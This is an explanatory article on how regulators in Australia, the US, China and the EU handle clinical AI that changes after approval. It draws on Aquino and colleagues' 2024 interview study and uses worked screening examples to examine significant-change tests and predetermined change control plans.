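# Yves Saint James Aquino on regulating clinical AI that changes after approval

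## The 2024 interview study and the problem it examined

Adaptive AI in healthcare is software whose behaviour can change after it enters clinical use, because it learns from new data. Device law developed around products that stay the same. A regulator assesses a version of a medical device before it goes on sale, and the approval covers that version. If the software then learns from patients and gives different answers, doctors are using a version the regulator never assessed, and they cannot tell from the original test results whether the learning has made it better or worse.

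Yves Saint James Aquino, a physician and philosopher at the University of Wollongong in Australia, and colleagues interviewed 72 experts in five countries who build, buy or regulate such software about this problem. *Defining change* (Aquino, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) describes four difficulties, two of which concern the word "change" itself.

### Locked and adaptive models

Some clinical AI programs read photographs of the retina to flag diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. The developer trains the model on a large set of labelled photographs, which sets its parameters, the numbers that turn an image into a result. In a locked model, the parameters stay fixed after approval, so the same photograph gets the same result until the developer releases a new version.

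A locked model can still become less accurate. If a clinic buys a camera that renders the retina slightly redder, or starts to see younger patients, the unchanged model may miss disease that it would have caught in testing. Engineers call this drift, and it is one reason to want a model that adapts.

The developer could adapt to the new camera through periodic retraining, which means collecting photographs from clinics, training the model again, testing it and releasing it as version 2. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's regulator of medicines and medical devices, gives a similar example in draft guidance from 2026. There, a manufacturer of eye-disease software wants to make it more accurate using evidence from its first two years on the Australian market. Version 2 may be better or worse than version 1, but it doesn't change by itself after training, so someone can test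 it before it is used on patients.

Under continuous learning, the program would adjust its own parameters during use, for instance each time an ophthalmologist confirmed or corrected a reading, without anyone deciding to release each update. It might adapt to the new camera before version 2 came out. It might also learn a false pattern from a run of unusual patients, or lose an old skill while acquiring a new one, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. If each copy learned only from its own clinic, two hospitals that bought the same product could be using different programs a year later.

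The meaning of "adaptive" varies between papers. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, a 2026 perspective article, uses it for both continuous learning and periodic retraining, but distinguishes the two because the frequency and scope of change affect both the risk and the feasibility of oversight. Aquino and colleagues refer in their abstract to "continuously learning or adaptive" AI, which does not make clear whether a retrained model is included.

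Continuous learning has been rare in practice. *Who moved my scan?*, a 2025 article on early adopters of healthcare AI, reports that developers often switch the learning off when a product goes into use to avoid a second approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator. When the FDA had cleared about 950 devices with AI in them, Fierce Biotech reported in *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?* that the agency had yet to approve one that could update itself. So the experts who spoke to Aquino were probably discussing mostly products they expected rather than ones they had used.

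### How a device reaches patients

Australia's procedure follows the usual order of device regulation, starting with the manufacturer's statement of the product's intended purpose. The TGA regulates by purpose, regardless of technology, so a program for diagnosing eye disease is a medical device whether it runs on a phone or a hospital server.

The purpose then helps determine the risk class. In *Regulation Of Software and AI*, a set of TGA slides, Duffy (2024) lists the factors for software, including whether the product diagnoses, monitors or treats, whether it recommends a treatment, whether a clinician or a consumer will use it, and how severe the effects of its information could be. A retina program that advises a specialist may therefore be in a different class from one that advises a patient at home, even if both use the same model.

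A device must then pass assessment and be entered in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before anyone may legally supply it, unless the law excludes or exempts it. The manufacturer of an AI device must hold evidence transparent enough for others to evaluate the device's safety and performance. Approval by a comparable overseas regulator can support the application.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its own updates. If new features or functions alter the device's intended purpose or performance, the TGA forbids the manufacturer to implement them until it has the necessary approvals, which may mean filing a Device Change Request. This is a problem for a continuously learning model because its learning is meant to alter performance. On a strict reading, the manufacturer would have to stop and ask permission repeatedly.

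Post-market monitoring continues for as long as the device is on sale. The manufacturer checks how the device performs in real use. The sponsor, the company accountable to the TGA for the device's supply in Australia, must be able to trace a reported problem.

This order works well when the clinic uses the version the regulator assessed, or one that someone has deliberately changed since. *Diverging regulatory DNA* describes the underlying assumption as validation at a fixed moment followed by stable performance. *Emerging Trends in National Artificial Intelligence Governance for Health*, a 2026 comparison of several countries, describes how regulators have begun to move from a single assessment at market entry towards continuing oversight, including schemes that approve some changes in advance.

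### Who asked, and whom they asked

Aquino has a medical degree from the University of the Philippines and a doctorate in the philosophy of medicine and bioethics from Macquarie University, according to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. He is a research fellow at the University of Wollongong's Australian Centre for Health Engagement, Evidence and Values. Much of his work concerns fairness. In a 2023 university profile, *UOW philosopher chosen for ABC TOP 5 Media Residency*, he described a project on why healthcare AI tends to work poorly for marginalised groups, or even against them.

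His seven co-authors on *Defining change* were Wendy Rogers, Susannah Sage Jacobson, Bernadette Richards, Nehmat Houssami, Maame Esi Woode, Helen Frazer and Stacy Carter. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded the work as part of a larger project on AI in diagnosis and screening, which began in 2020. Macquarie University's description of the project, *The algorithm will see you now*, is based on the belief that algorithmic diagnosis was imminent and that health services were not ready for it. The team chose breast cancer and cardiovascular disease as its main cases.

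According to its abstract, *Defining change* draws on semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from a list of topics but follows up on promising answers. The 72 participants were involved in developing, acquiring, deploying or regulating healthcare AI. They came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom, so poorer health systems were not represented.

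Two earlier papers probably draw on the same interviews as *Defining change*. They are *Utopia versus dystopia* (Aquino, Rogers and colleagues, 2022), on whether AI will erode clinicians' skills, and *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (Aquino, Carter and colleagues, 2023). Both report 72 interviews with the same breakdown of professions, and *Utopia versus dystopia* names the same grant as *Defining change*. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, so the details in the next two paragraphs are attributed only to the earlier papers.

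In those papers, the 72 interviewees were 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts, 10 developers, 8 researchers, 7 entrepreneurs, 5 healthcare administrators and 3 consumer representatives. The team advertised on Twitter and through newsletters and mailing lists, approached people with a public profile in the field, and later invited experts who could fill gaps in the analysis. Aquino interviewed each person by Zoom or telephone for between 20 and 90 minutes. He did not ask everyone every question.

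The analysis combined two established methods. The team used constructivist grounded theory to build categories from the transcripts while interviewing continued, so that early answers shaped later questions, and the framework approach to sort summaries and excerpts by theme. Recruitment ended at saturation, when further interviews stopped adding to the core themes. The journal received the paper on skills in May 2022. If *Defining change* used the same interviews, they all predate the release of ChatGPT that November, and the most recent was more than two years old when the paper appeared in September 2024.

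Interview studies are good for finding out which views exist and what reasons people give for them. In the bias paper, a small group of participants denied that medical AI had a bias problem, and one developer explained that "An image is just an image". A questionnaire would have recorded the denial but probably missed the reasoning. Aquino and colleagues rejected the denial as factually wrong, but the interviews could not establish that, so they needed other people's measurements of how algorithms treat different groups of patients.

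If a regulator tells an interviewer that a rule for adaptive AI is unworkable, that is evidence of the regulator's opinion, and only a trial of the rule would show whether it works. The sample also can't show how common a view is, because the team picked participants for their knowledge and for the variety of their views. In the paper on skills, Aquino and colleagues warn that some participants who buy, deploy or regulate AI did not know its technical details and may have been speculating. This problem seems more serious for continuous learning, which few of them can have seen in use.

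In the abstract of *Defining change*, Aquino and his seven co-authors write that adaptive AI is not yet in wide use partly because existing device regulation is unfit for it. They make this claim in the study's objective, before reporting any results, as a starting point for the research. The interviews could show that experts share this view, but not that it is true.

### AI as a product to regulate

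According to the abstract, the experts perceived four challenges: AI applications are complex to regulate as products, there is no accepted definition of an adaptive change, approaches differ on which adaptive changes are significant, and it is unclear how regulation applies to adaptive change. The authors propose addressing these challenges through high-level coordination among the bodies involved.

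The eight authors conclude that the complexity of adaptive AI has regulatory implications unlike those of traditional drugs and devices. A tablet, for example, has a fixed composition, a factory and a labelled box. Tony Lawler, the head of the TGA, drew a similar contrast in *AI and the TGA*, an interview with the medical news outlet AusDoc, saying that AI "defies regulation under the same paradigm as previous therapeutic goods". But he also said that the TGA was coping with AI software under its existing approach to devices, a much more optimistic view than the authors' premise.

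The TGA's own review adds some detail to the complaint. The agency consulted industry, clinicians and consumers during 2024 and published the results in July 2025 as *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*. The replies show that people who work under Australian law do face this difficulty, but they don't show what Aquino's interviewees had in mind, because these were different people answering a regulator's questions. The TGA judged its legislation largely appropriate and identified several definitions that need more work.

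Software companies do not recognise themselves in the legal term "manufacturer", and neither do clinicians whose ordinary practice may include what the law regards as manufacturing. A hospital team that adjusts a retina program to suit its own patients could plausibly be manufacturing in the legal sense without suspecting it. TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a summary of the consultation, reports that 78% of stakeholders from healthcare and therapeutic goods said the law's vocabulary is not intuitive to software developers. That figure covers only those who took part in the consultation, and people with a grievance are more likely to take part.

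The definition of "supply" is a separate problem, because controls on supply suit goods that are shipped from one party to another. A doctor can open an AI program in a browser while it runs on a server abroad, where the TGA may have no jurisdiction. If an Australian company only hosts the platform, it is unclear which business is the sponsor. The TGA concluded that it should review the definition so that the law properly covers online access.

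It can also be unclear whether a product is a medical device. Digital scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes. Their developers say that they only summarise, which would keep them outside device law. Users told the TGA that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments that the clinician never mentioned, and a program that does this meets the definition of a device. Some scribes may therefore be on the market illegally, without any safety assessment. The regulatory procedure depends on the purpose that the manufacturer declares, but these scribes do more than their declared purpose, and a product can do so without learning anything after release.

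Assigning responsibility is even harder. The offences in Australia's Therapeutic Goods Act apply to a "person", and some are strict liability offences, for which a prosecutor need not prove intent or fault. Participants in the review doubted that this wording identifies the right party when an AI system's output is the offending act, particularly if whoever deployed the system did not know what it had produced. The TGA recommended further review of the wording. Continuous learning would make the problem worse, since the output might come from a version of the model that neither its manufacturer nor the hospital had tested.

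## What counts as a change, and when a change is significant

A regulator reviewing changes to a clinical model has to know what counts as a change and which changes matter enough to review. The experts in *Defining change* saw no settled answer to either question. Aquino and colleagues think the findings reflect potentially competing interests among the groups involved, as well as differences between regulators and legislators around the world.

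Different interests could lead to different definitions of a significant change. A manufacturer pays for each new review, so it has a reason to want a high threshold. A hospital that must handle the extra referrals after an update might want notice of much smaller changes. This is an inference from their incentives, and Aquino's team does not report it in the abstract.

One answer is that every adaptation counts. Anthony Weiss, a physician, takes this view in a commentary summarised in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* (2024), a research brief from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. He argues that adaptation by definition produces a machine quite different from the one the regulator approved. He would rather treat such a system as a learning healthcare provider, on the model of medical apprenticeship. His definition is clear, but it doesn't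 help a regulator choose what to review, because a continuously learning model might change after every patient. The apprenticeship model is also limited because a bad software update can reach every hospital on the same day, affecting far more patients than one trainee's bad habit.

### Kinds of change

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a plan for later changes that the regulator approves in advance. When a manufacturer submits one, the FDA wants to know whether updates will take effect automatically or only when a person releases them. According to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, the manufacturer should also state whether the changes will be the same on every device or will depend on the clinic or patient.

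A person can deliberately influence an automatic update, and the manufacturer might never know. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, imagine doctors choosing which data to enter to steer the model, much as people try to manage their recommendations on Spotify or Netflix.

A user can also change a system's behaviour without any learning. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of an employer who lowers the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants in the vendor's settings menu. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same. A hospital could similarly lower the score at which a program flags a scan.

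A model's performance can also drift while its software stays locked. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* cites models that predict acute kidney injury, which can lose their calibration without any retraining. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 develop the condition. When patients or treatments change, the predicted risks may become wrong, and the developer can correct them by recalibrating the output. But developers may struggle to tell whether recalibration is maintenance or a modification that needs review. If a rule covered only changes to the software, a developer could need permission to recalibrate a model even though its deterioration had triggered no review.

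The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, takes a broader view of what can go wrong. Its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for manufacturers, lists among the risks changes in patient demographics and in general-purpose models that a device incorporates from another company. For example, if a device writes reports using another company's language model, that company may replace the model, which could change the reports. IMDRF also warns that clinicians may come to rely too heavily on a device and lose clinical knowledge, an effect that may not show up in testing.

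The draft makes some recommendations for adaptive models and says that tracking training data and model versions is especially important for them. It also says that these models may need additional considerations, which it does not try to cover fully. The draft appeared a year and a half after *Defining change*, so the gap that the experts described had been only partly filled by then.

### The same product at two hospitals

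The philosophers Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish two ways in which an adaptive model can vary. Diachronic evolution is change over time, so the same scan can get different answers in January and June. Synchronic variation is a difference between copies of the model at the same moment, so the same scan can get different answers at two hospitals. They argue that earlier writers overlooked this distinction and underestimated the differences between sites.

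Those differences make more work for the regulator. If copies learn separately, a test of one copy is weak evidence about the rest, and someone has to monitor each of them. Having more copies also makes it more likely that one will go badly wrong and damage confidence in all of them. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a model for predicting pneumonia deaths that learned to class patients with asthma as low risk because of a true but misleading pattern in its training data. An adaptive copy could learn a similar pattern at one hospital while copies elsewhere kept working normally.

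Change over time need not be unfair if every patient gets the improved version. Local learning could make care fairer or less fair. At a clinic that mostly serves a minority group, a copy that learns from its patients might serve that group better than a locked model trained largely on other people. At another clinic, learning might stall at a local minimum, where no small adjustment to the parameters improves the model although better settings exist. Patients there would get worse care than patients at other clinics using a product with the same name and approval.

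Consent is a narrower problem. Doctors don't normally tell patients which software informed their advice, so Hatherley and Sparrow expect little effect on consent when a model only supports decisions. They are more concerned about models that help deliver treatment, such as robotic surgery. The risks may differ when a patient returns for a second procedure or moves to another hospital. A standard leaflet would not be enough, and the manufacturer may be unable to specify the risks of a particular copy of the model.

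Manufacturers can sometimes prevent copies from diverging through federated learning, in which hospitals help train a shared model while keeping their data on site. This requires computing equipment and standardised data that many hospitals may not be able to afford. It also raises a fairness problem, because a single model may work best for the largest group of patients or be mediocre for everyone. A rule requiring identical copies could therefore harm the patients whom local learning would have helped.

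This is a strong argument against treating uniformity as fair in itself. Its practical importance is hard to judge because Hatherley and Sparrow had no approved adaptive products whose divergence they could measure.

### Tests of significance

Whether a change counts as significant can depend on the test used to judge it, as a hypothetical example from breast screening shows. Suppose a program reads mammograms and the screening service recalls every woman whose scan the program flags. Of 20,000 women screened, 100 have cancer. Version 1 has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90 of the 100 cancers. Its specificity is 95%, meaning it clears 95% of the 19,900 healthy women and flags the other 995. The manufacturer then retrains the model on newer scans. Version 2 has a sensitivity and specificity of 93%, so it finds 3 more cancers and recalls 398 more healthy women.

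If a change is significant only when it alters the intended purpose, version 2 needs no review, because it looks for the same disease in the same women. This rule is easy to apply, because the manufacturer can compare the two written statements of purpose before training begins. It would require a review if the manufacturer began to sell a program tested on women over 50 for use in women of 30. But version 2 could miss half the cancers and still have the same purpose, so the rule is useful only alongside another that covers performance.

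*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) explains that China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), separates major from minor changes by whether they would affect a device's safety and effectiveness. The best argument for this test is that patients care about both. Taken literally, however, it makes almost every retraining major, since retraining is usually meant to make a model more effective. The test also leaves open how to weigh a gain against a loss. Version 2 recalls about 133 more healthy women for each extra cancer it finds. Whether a service would accept that might depend on how many radiologists it has and how long its waiting list is.

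The NMPA's guideline makes the test more workable by dividing changes by cause. If the manufacturer changes the algorithm, the change is normally major and goes back to the regulator. If the manufacturer only adds training data, the change is major when performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. Otherwise the manufacturer can handle it under its own quality management system. The NMPA does not currently allow a model to keep learning in clinical use. Liu and Yu, whose affiliations include a device maker's research institute, expect that such learning would very probably produce major changes.

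This gives manufacturers a definite procedure and spares the regulator from reviewing every small data update. But statistical significance reflects how confidently one can rule out chance, which depends heavily on the number of patients, and does not measure how much a difference matters.

Suppose the manufacturer tests version 1 on one sample of 20,000 women and version 2 on a separate sample of the same size and mix. The fall in specificity is more than eight times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so the test would easily detect it. The gain in sensitivity is harder to detect because each sample has only 100 cancers, of which version 1 finds 90 and version 2 finds 93. A difference at least that large would occur about 45% of the time even if the two versions were equally sensitive. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the manufacturer would need roughly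 1,350 cancers in each sample, which means about 270,000 women per sample.

Running both versions on the same women would be a more precise comparison, but still not precise enough here. Even if version 2 found all the original 90 cancers and 3 more, a result that lopsided would arise by chance one time in four.

Version 2 would count as major because of its specificity. An update that lost three points of sensitivity and left specificity unchanged would be more worrying. With 100 cancers in each sample, the test would probably class it as minor, even though it missed three more cancers. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid review would also have an incentive to test on fewer patients. Regulators could reverse that incentive by requiring the manufacturer to show that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin, because a small sample would then make approval harder. A loss of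 sensitivity is even harder to detect in minority groups, who contribute fewer cancers to any sample. Liu and Yu report that the NMPA gives limited guidance on measuring fairness.

*Diverging regulatory DNA* proposes an international classification of changes with a similar technical basis. The classification would distinguish recalibration, retraining within a fixed architecture, and changes to the architecture, with review requirements for each. This would reduce the uncertainty over maintenance. But the technical size of a change is a poor guide to its clinical effect. A hospital might get much the same results as version 2 just by lowering the score at which version 1 flags a scan.

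Under the European Union's AI Act, whether a change is significant also depends on whether the manufacturer planned it. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, the check before a product goes on the market. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. For models that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined and documented at the initial assessment. Schnurr explains that these changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

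Version 2 could therefore count as a substantial modification or be exempt. If the manufacturer had documented that retraining might lower specificity to 92%, and the assessment had covered this, the update would probably be exempt. If the documented limit was 94%, the exemption would not apply. Without any plan, the outcome would depend on whether a two-point fall affects compliance, for instance with the Act's accuracy requirement. Schnurr thinks the line between a routine update and a substantial modification is unclear enough to need official criteria and lists of examples. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series in which his paper appeared, and companies that sell AI would benefit from a predictable threshold.

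The European approach can accommodate continuous learning, and it makes manufacturers set limits before patients are exposed to the changes. But the provider chooses how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a broader plan leaves fewer later changes to review.

A planned change can also cause harm outside the product. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's manufacturer recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ward program now receives scores on a different scale from the ones it was validated on, and may miss patients who are deteriorating. Probably neither product has undergone a substantial modification, yet the hospital's system as a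 whole may be less safe.

Medical devices in the EU also face a separate test, which is whether an update is a "significant change" under the Medical Device Regulation. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork of a new conformity assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a static model instead of an adaptive one. This supports the premise of *Defining change* that regulation is partly why adaptive AI is rare, but it is expert opinion, and one of the five authors works for the device maker Philips. Freyer and colleagues also report that lawmakers have delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028, so there is little practical experience of the Act's test in medicine.

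### Small losses that add up

A test of performance also needs a baseline. Suppose a rule allows an update without review as long as sensitivity falls by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. The manufacturer releases six updates to version 1 of the screening program, each half a point less sensitive than the version before. Every update passes, but sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 87%, and the program now misses three more cancers among 20,000 women.

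Comparing each update with the last version the regulator approved would stop this decline at the third update, which is 1.5 points below that version. China's rule has this advantage because it measures change from the last registration, and the TGA's 2026 draft guidance has its own rule on cumulative drift. Limits documented under the AI Act could also stop the decline if the manufacturer stated them as fixed levels, such as a minimum sensitivity of 89%, rather than as permitted changes between versions.

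Even with a fixed baseline, the manufacturer needs enough patients to detect a change. In a sample with 100 cancers, half a percentage point of sensitivity is half a cancer, so the manufacturer could not measure the individual steps. A significance test on two such samples would probably miss even the full three-point loss.

The approved version can also become a misleading baseline as conditions change. Suppose hospitals have bought new scanners since approval, and on the new images version 1 would find only 85% of cancers, while the latest version finds 87%. That is below the 90% the regulator originally approved, but better than version 1 would do today. If the regulator looked only at the original 90% and ordered the hospitals to go back to version 1, the hospitals would miss more cancers.

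## Approving planned changes in advance, and what this leaves out

In 2024 Aquino and colleagues described existing device regulation as "not fit for purpose" for the adaptive features of AI. Ten months later the TGA published its review of Australian law and judged the framework largely appropriate for the growing use of AI. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the TGA was assessing its rules for medical AI in general, and nearly all medical AI is locked.

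The TGA was much less confident about adaptive AI. It acknowledged that the framework "has not yet been tested against devices that are constantly evolving" and that it may be hard to tell when a significant change has occurred. Reassessing such a device after each one would probably become slow and expensive. Few adaptive or generative devices existed, and developers and assessors mostly settled change control case by case. The favourable verdict is therefore based on experience with locked models, which is weak evidence about models that learn. In *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, TGA slides from July 2026, Harradine gives a figure of 91% for the framework being largely fit for purpose, but doesn't explain what it is a percentage of. If it is a share of the people consulted, few of them can have tried the framework on an adaptive device.

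The experts in *Defining change* also thought it unclear how regulation applies to adaptive change. Participants in the TGA's review had the same complaint, and wanted to know what counts as a significant change in software and how the TGA assesses and approves changes to adaptive models. Because the two groups were questioned separately, their agreement makes the finding more credible than it would be from the interviews alone.

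The TGA responded mostly by promising guidance. Its review called for more work on legal definitions but left open whether to amend the law or just explain it (Finding 1). It kept the essential principles, the safety and performance requirements for all devices, unchanged, but called for more guidance with worked examples (Finding 6). It rejected special definitions or legal requirements for particular types of AI, so adaptive AI will have no separate law (Finding 7). It also called for technical guidance on adaptive and generative AI "as expeditiously as possible" (Finding 11). Aquino and colleagues wanted more, including new governance mechanisms for overseeing adaptive changes. In July 2026 Harradine still listed the review of definitions as work to be done. By then the TGA had drafted guidance on PCCPs, the change plans that regulators approve in advance.

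### How a plan works

A manufacturer can propose a PCCP in its first application or when it applies to change a device already on sale. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) divides the plan into three parts. The example below illustrates them with invented numbers for a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy.

The description of changes sets out what the manufacturer wants to do and why. Here the manufacturer might propose to retrain the model once a year on new photographs from clinics, without changing its architecture.

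The change plan covers testing and release. The manufacturer might commit to testing each retrained model on 5,000 photographs never used for training, and to releasing the model only if sensitivity is at least 90% and specificity at least 88%. IMDRF wants such criteria to be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The manufacturer must also explain how it will record a failed test, keep the failed version out of clinics, and tell users about the versions it releases.

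The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes, separately and together. Suppose the plan also adds support for a new camera. The retrained model might work well with the old camera, and the old model might work well with the new camera, but the retrained model might still do badly with the new camera. Testing each change separately would miss this.

Once the regulator has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. If next year's model reaches 92% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the manufacturer can release it to the clinics. If the following year's model reaches 94% sensitivity but only 85% specificity, the manufacturer must hold it back because its specificity is below the plan's limit, even though it detects more disease. Adding glaucoma detection would change the intended purpose and need an ordinary application.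 Revising the plan, such as by lowering the specificity limit, would probably need fresh authorisation too.

A plan prevents many arguments about whether a change is significant, because the manufacturer and the regulator agree on limits before anyone retrains the model. Regulators still need to define significant changes, because a PCCP is for changes that would otherwise need authorisation. IMDRF warns that countries may define those changes differently, so a company selling the retina program in several countries might have to include the annual retraining in its plan for one regulator and leave it out for another.

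### From the FDA to Australia

According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, the FDA introduced the idea in a 2019 discussion paper on changes to AI devices. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that the agency had allowed PCCPs in applications for some time before a 2022 law gave it explicit authority to accept them. The interviews behind *Defining change* had probably finished before the law passed that December, so some of the uncertainty the experts described may have eased since.

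The FDA published draft guidance on plans for AI devices in 2023. Its final guidance is largely the same but adds a section on tracking a plan's versions. The current requirements, as *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* describes them, match IMDRF's three parts. The British and Canadian regulators developed PCCPs alongside the FDA, and Singapore adopted a similar programme in December 2024, according to *Emerging Trends in National Artificial Intelligence Governance for Health*.

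IMDRF consulted on a draft in 2025 and published its final text on 6 August 2026. The text is not binding, and IMDRF deliberately avoids listing which changes a plan may include. The TGA helped to write the IMDRF draft and based the Australian draft on it. The TGA consulted on its draft from 10 April to 5 June 2026, before the IMDRF text was final, and appears not to have published a final version by early December.

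The FDA had approved no continuously learning device when Fierce Biotech reported on the subject in about 2024, and no regulator appears to have authorised one since. There is also little evidence about how well PCCPs work for periodic retraining, the use they suit best. IMDRF expects PCCPs to bring quicker updates, fewer submissions and better health outcomes, but gives no figures on how many devices have a plan or how they performed after updates.

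### What the Australian draft would allow

The TGA draft's first example of a suitable plan is for the eye-disease software, which its manufacturer wants to make more accurate after two years on the Australian market. The manufacturer can retrain the software under a PCCP if it submits its test protocols in advance and specifies what data it will collect from clinics and how it will tell users about this monitoring. The patient population and the intended purpose must stay the same.

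In one TGA example, a phone app runs on Apple's iOS and the manufacturer plans an Android version within three years. If the app is in Class IIb or lower, a PCCP can cover the Android version through a Device Change Request. If it is in Class III, the highest risk class, Australian law treats versions for different operating systems as different kinds of device, so the manufacturer must submit a new application for the Android version even if it planned the change in advance.

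A stricter rule for the most dangerous devices is reasonable, but the draft does not exclude Class III devices from retraining under a plan, and only asks for more detailed documents when the risk is higher. A manufacturer might therefore get advance approval to retrain the model in a Class III app, which could change the advice patients receive, but not to offer the same advice on an Android phone. The difference comes from the older legal definition of a kind of device, which a PCCP cannot override.

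The TGA would exclude several sorts of change from any plan:

- changes to the original intended purpose
- open-ended entries such as "future improvements"
- changes to hardware or materials
- changes to safety-critical features, including clinical decision logic, alarms and fail-safe behaviour
- unplanned changes made in response to complaints, security incidents or poor performance in use.

Excluding unplanned responses matters most for drift. A manufacturer can write a trigger into its plan, for example to retrain if sensitivity in clinics falls below 91%. But if doctors report that the program misreads patients who have had a particular eye operation, and the plan does not mention such patients, the manufacturer must use the ordinary route. So a PCCP may speed up a routine improvement but not an urgent repair. The TGA's caution is understandable, since a company rushing to fix a newly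 discovered fault may well introduce another.

A plan must also explain how the manufacturer will monitor cumulative change and check that the evidence still supports the device's purpose and level of risk. The TGA may later ask for performance figures at the start, after each update and across all updates. Those figures would reveal a series of small losses that each passed its own test. But the draft doesn't set a maximum cumulative loss. It mentions performance floors for retraining and lets the manufacturer propose the level, so the protection depends on how carefully the TGA examines that proposal.

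The draft separately requires the manufacturer to explain why the data it uses for retraining or validation remains relevant to Australia's demographics, ethnic groups, range of disease, clinical practice and equipment. The manufacturer must also assess bias in the model's performance for subgroups of the population. It does not have to collect the data in Australia, so it could retrain on American photographs if it made a good enough case for their relevance.

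### Retraining and clinical decision logic

The TGA would let a plan include retraining but not changes that "alter clinical decision logic". This distinction is hard to draw in a neural network, because the parameters determine which photographs the program flags, and retraining changes the parameters. If decision logic means the whole process from photograph to result, the exclusion would rule out the retraining that the TGA gives as its first example.

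The TGA probably means something narrower. It also permits updates to the algorithm in laboratory test software, provided that the "clinical decision thresholds" stay fixed. This suggests that an update may change how the model scores a patient but not the rule for acting on the score.

Even this narrower line can separate two changes that have the same effect. Suppose the retina program scores each photograph from 0 to 100 and refers anyone who scores 50 or more. After retraining, healthy eyes score slightly higher, so the program refers too many people and fails its specificity test. Raising the threshold to 55 would fix the problem. The manufacturer could instead add a final step that rescales the scores, so that a 55 becomes a 50. Every patient would get the same referral decision either way, yet raising the threshold looks like a change to decision logic, while rescaling looks like part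 of retraining.

A limit on results, such as a maximum share of patients referred, would treat the two fixes alike. The TGA may yet clarify the point, since it asked in its consultation form whether the draft clearly explained what a PCCP can and cannot cover.

### Plans approved overseas

Many plans would probably reach Australia already approved by another regulator. According to the TGA, over 85% of the devices supplied in Australia rely on overseas certification, excluding devices that manufacturers certify themselves. Under the TGA draft, a sponsor can use a plan approved by a comparable overseas regulator if the same regulator's approval also supports the device. For example, a company that entered the Australian market with a European certificate could not add a plan approved by the FDA.

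The sponsor must provide proof of the overseas approval and a summary of how the plan applies to the software. The TGA will use the plan if it selects the application for audit or review, but otherwise would not normally review the plan in detail.

This is hard to reconcile with the requirements on Australian data. If the FDA approved a plan to retrain the retina program on photographs from American clinics, it would have no particular reason to ask whether the patients resembled Australian patients or the cameras matched those in Australian clinics. The TGA would have a reason to ask, but without an audit it would not normally look closely at the manufacturer's answer. The retrained model might therefore reach patients before anyone outside the company had checked that part of the plan.

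The TGA has a reasonable case for relying on other regulators. Australia is a small market, and repeating a larger regulator's work would raise costs and delay useful products. The review's Finding 14 recommends that Australia's framework be "responsive and reactive" to developments elsewhere "rather than proactive". The TGA also keeps some control after approval. It can ask for the test results behind any update, including failures, and sponsors must keep records that show whether a reported problem came from a change under the plan. But these powers help mainly once someone has noticed a problem. The TGA could modestly improve this arrangement by reading the section on Australian data in every overseas plan and relying on the other regulator for the rest.

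### Changes that nobody can describe in advance

Regulators accept limits on what a change plan can cover partly because they have to review each plan. IMDRF wants changes specific enough for an assessor to judge their safety, and suggests limiting their number. Some agencies must meet a statutory review deadline even when an application includes a plan. The TGA warns that it may reject a plan with too many changes or very complex ones. The Australian health department defended the limits as a protection for patients. A spokesperson told The Medical Republic (*TGA giving AI updates a longer leash*) that approval would cover only "relatively low risk manageable changes".

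For most products, requiring a new application for every retraining also has a drawback, because the manufacturer may leave the model locked while patients and equipment change. Under a PCCP, the TGA still requires clinical evidence and testing. The plan affects only when, or whether, the TGA examines that evidence.

Continuous learning fits this arrangement poorly, although neither IMDRF nor the TGA explicitly rules it out. Both let a manufacturer propose automatic updates and updates that differ between sites. A plan could in theory allow the retina program to adjust itself at each clinic, with software running the acceptance test before each adjustment takes effect.

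Tests sometimes pass harmful updates, and frequent updates make this more likely. Suppose a test wrongly passes one in 20 harmful updates. With a single update a year, that may be tolerable. But if the model is updated every week and a quarter of the proposed updates are harmful, 13 harmful updates are tested each year, and the chance that at least one gets through is about 49%. This assumes that each test uses new photographs, which an expert has to label. Reusing the same photographs would gradually favour models that happened to do well on them. If the model learned separately at each clinic, the manufacturer would need to repeat this testing for every copy.

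Some participants in the TGA review suggested constant, real-time monitoring and evaluation. The TGA thought this was probably impractical without other AI systems to do the reviewing, which would also need validation.

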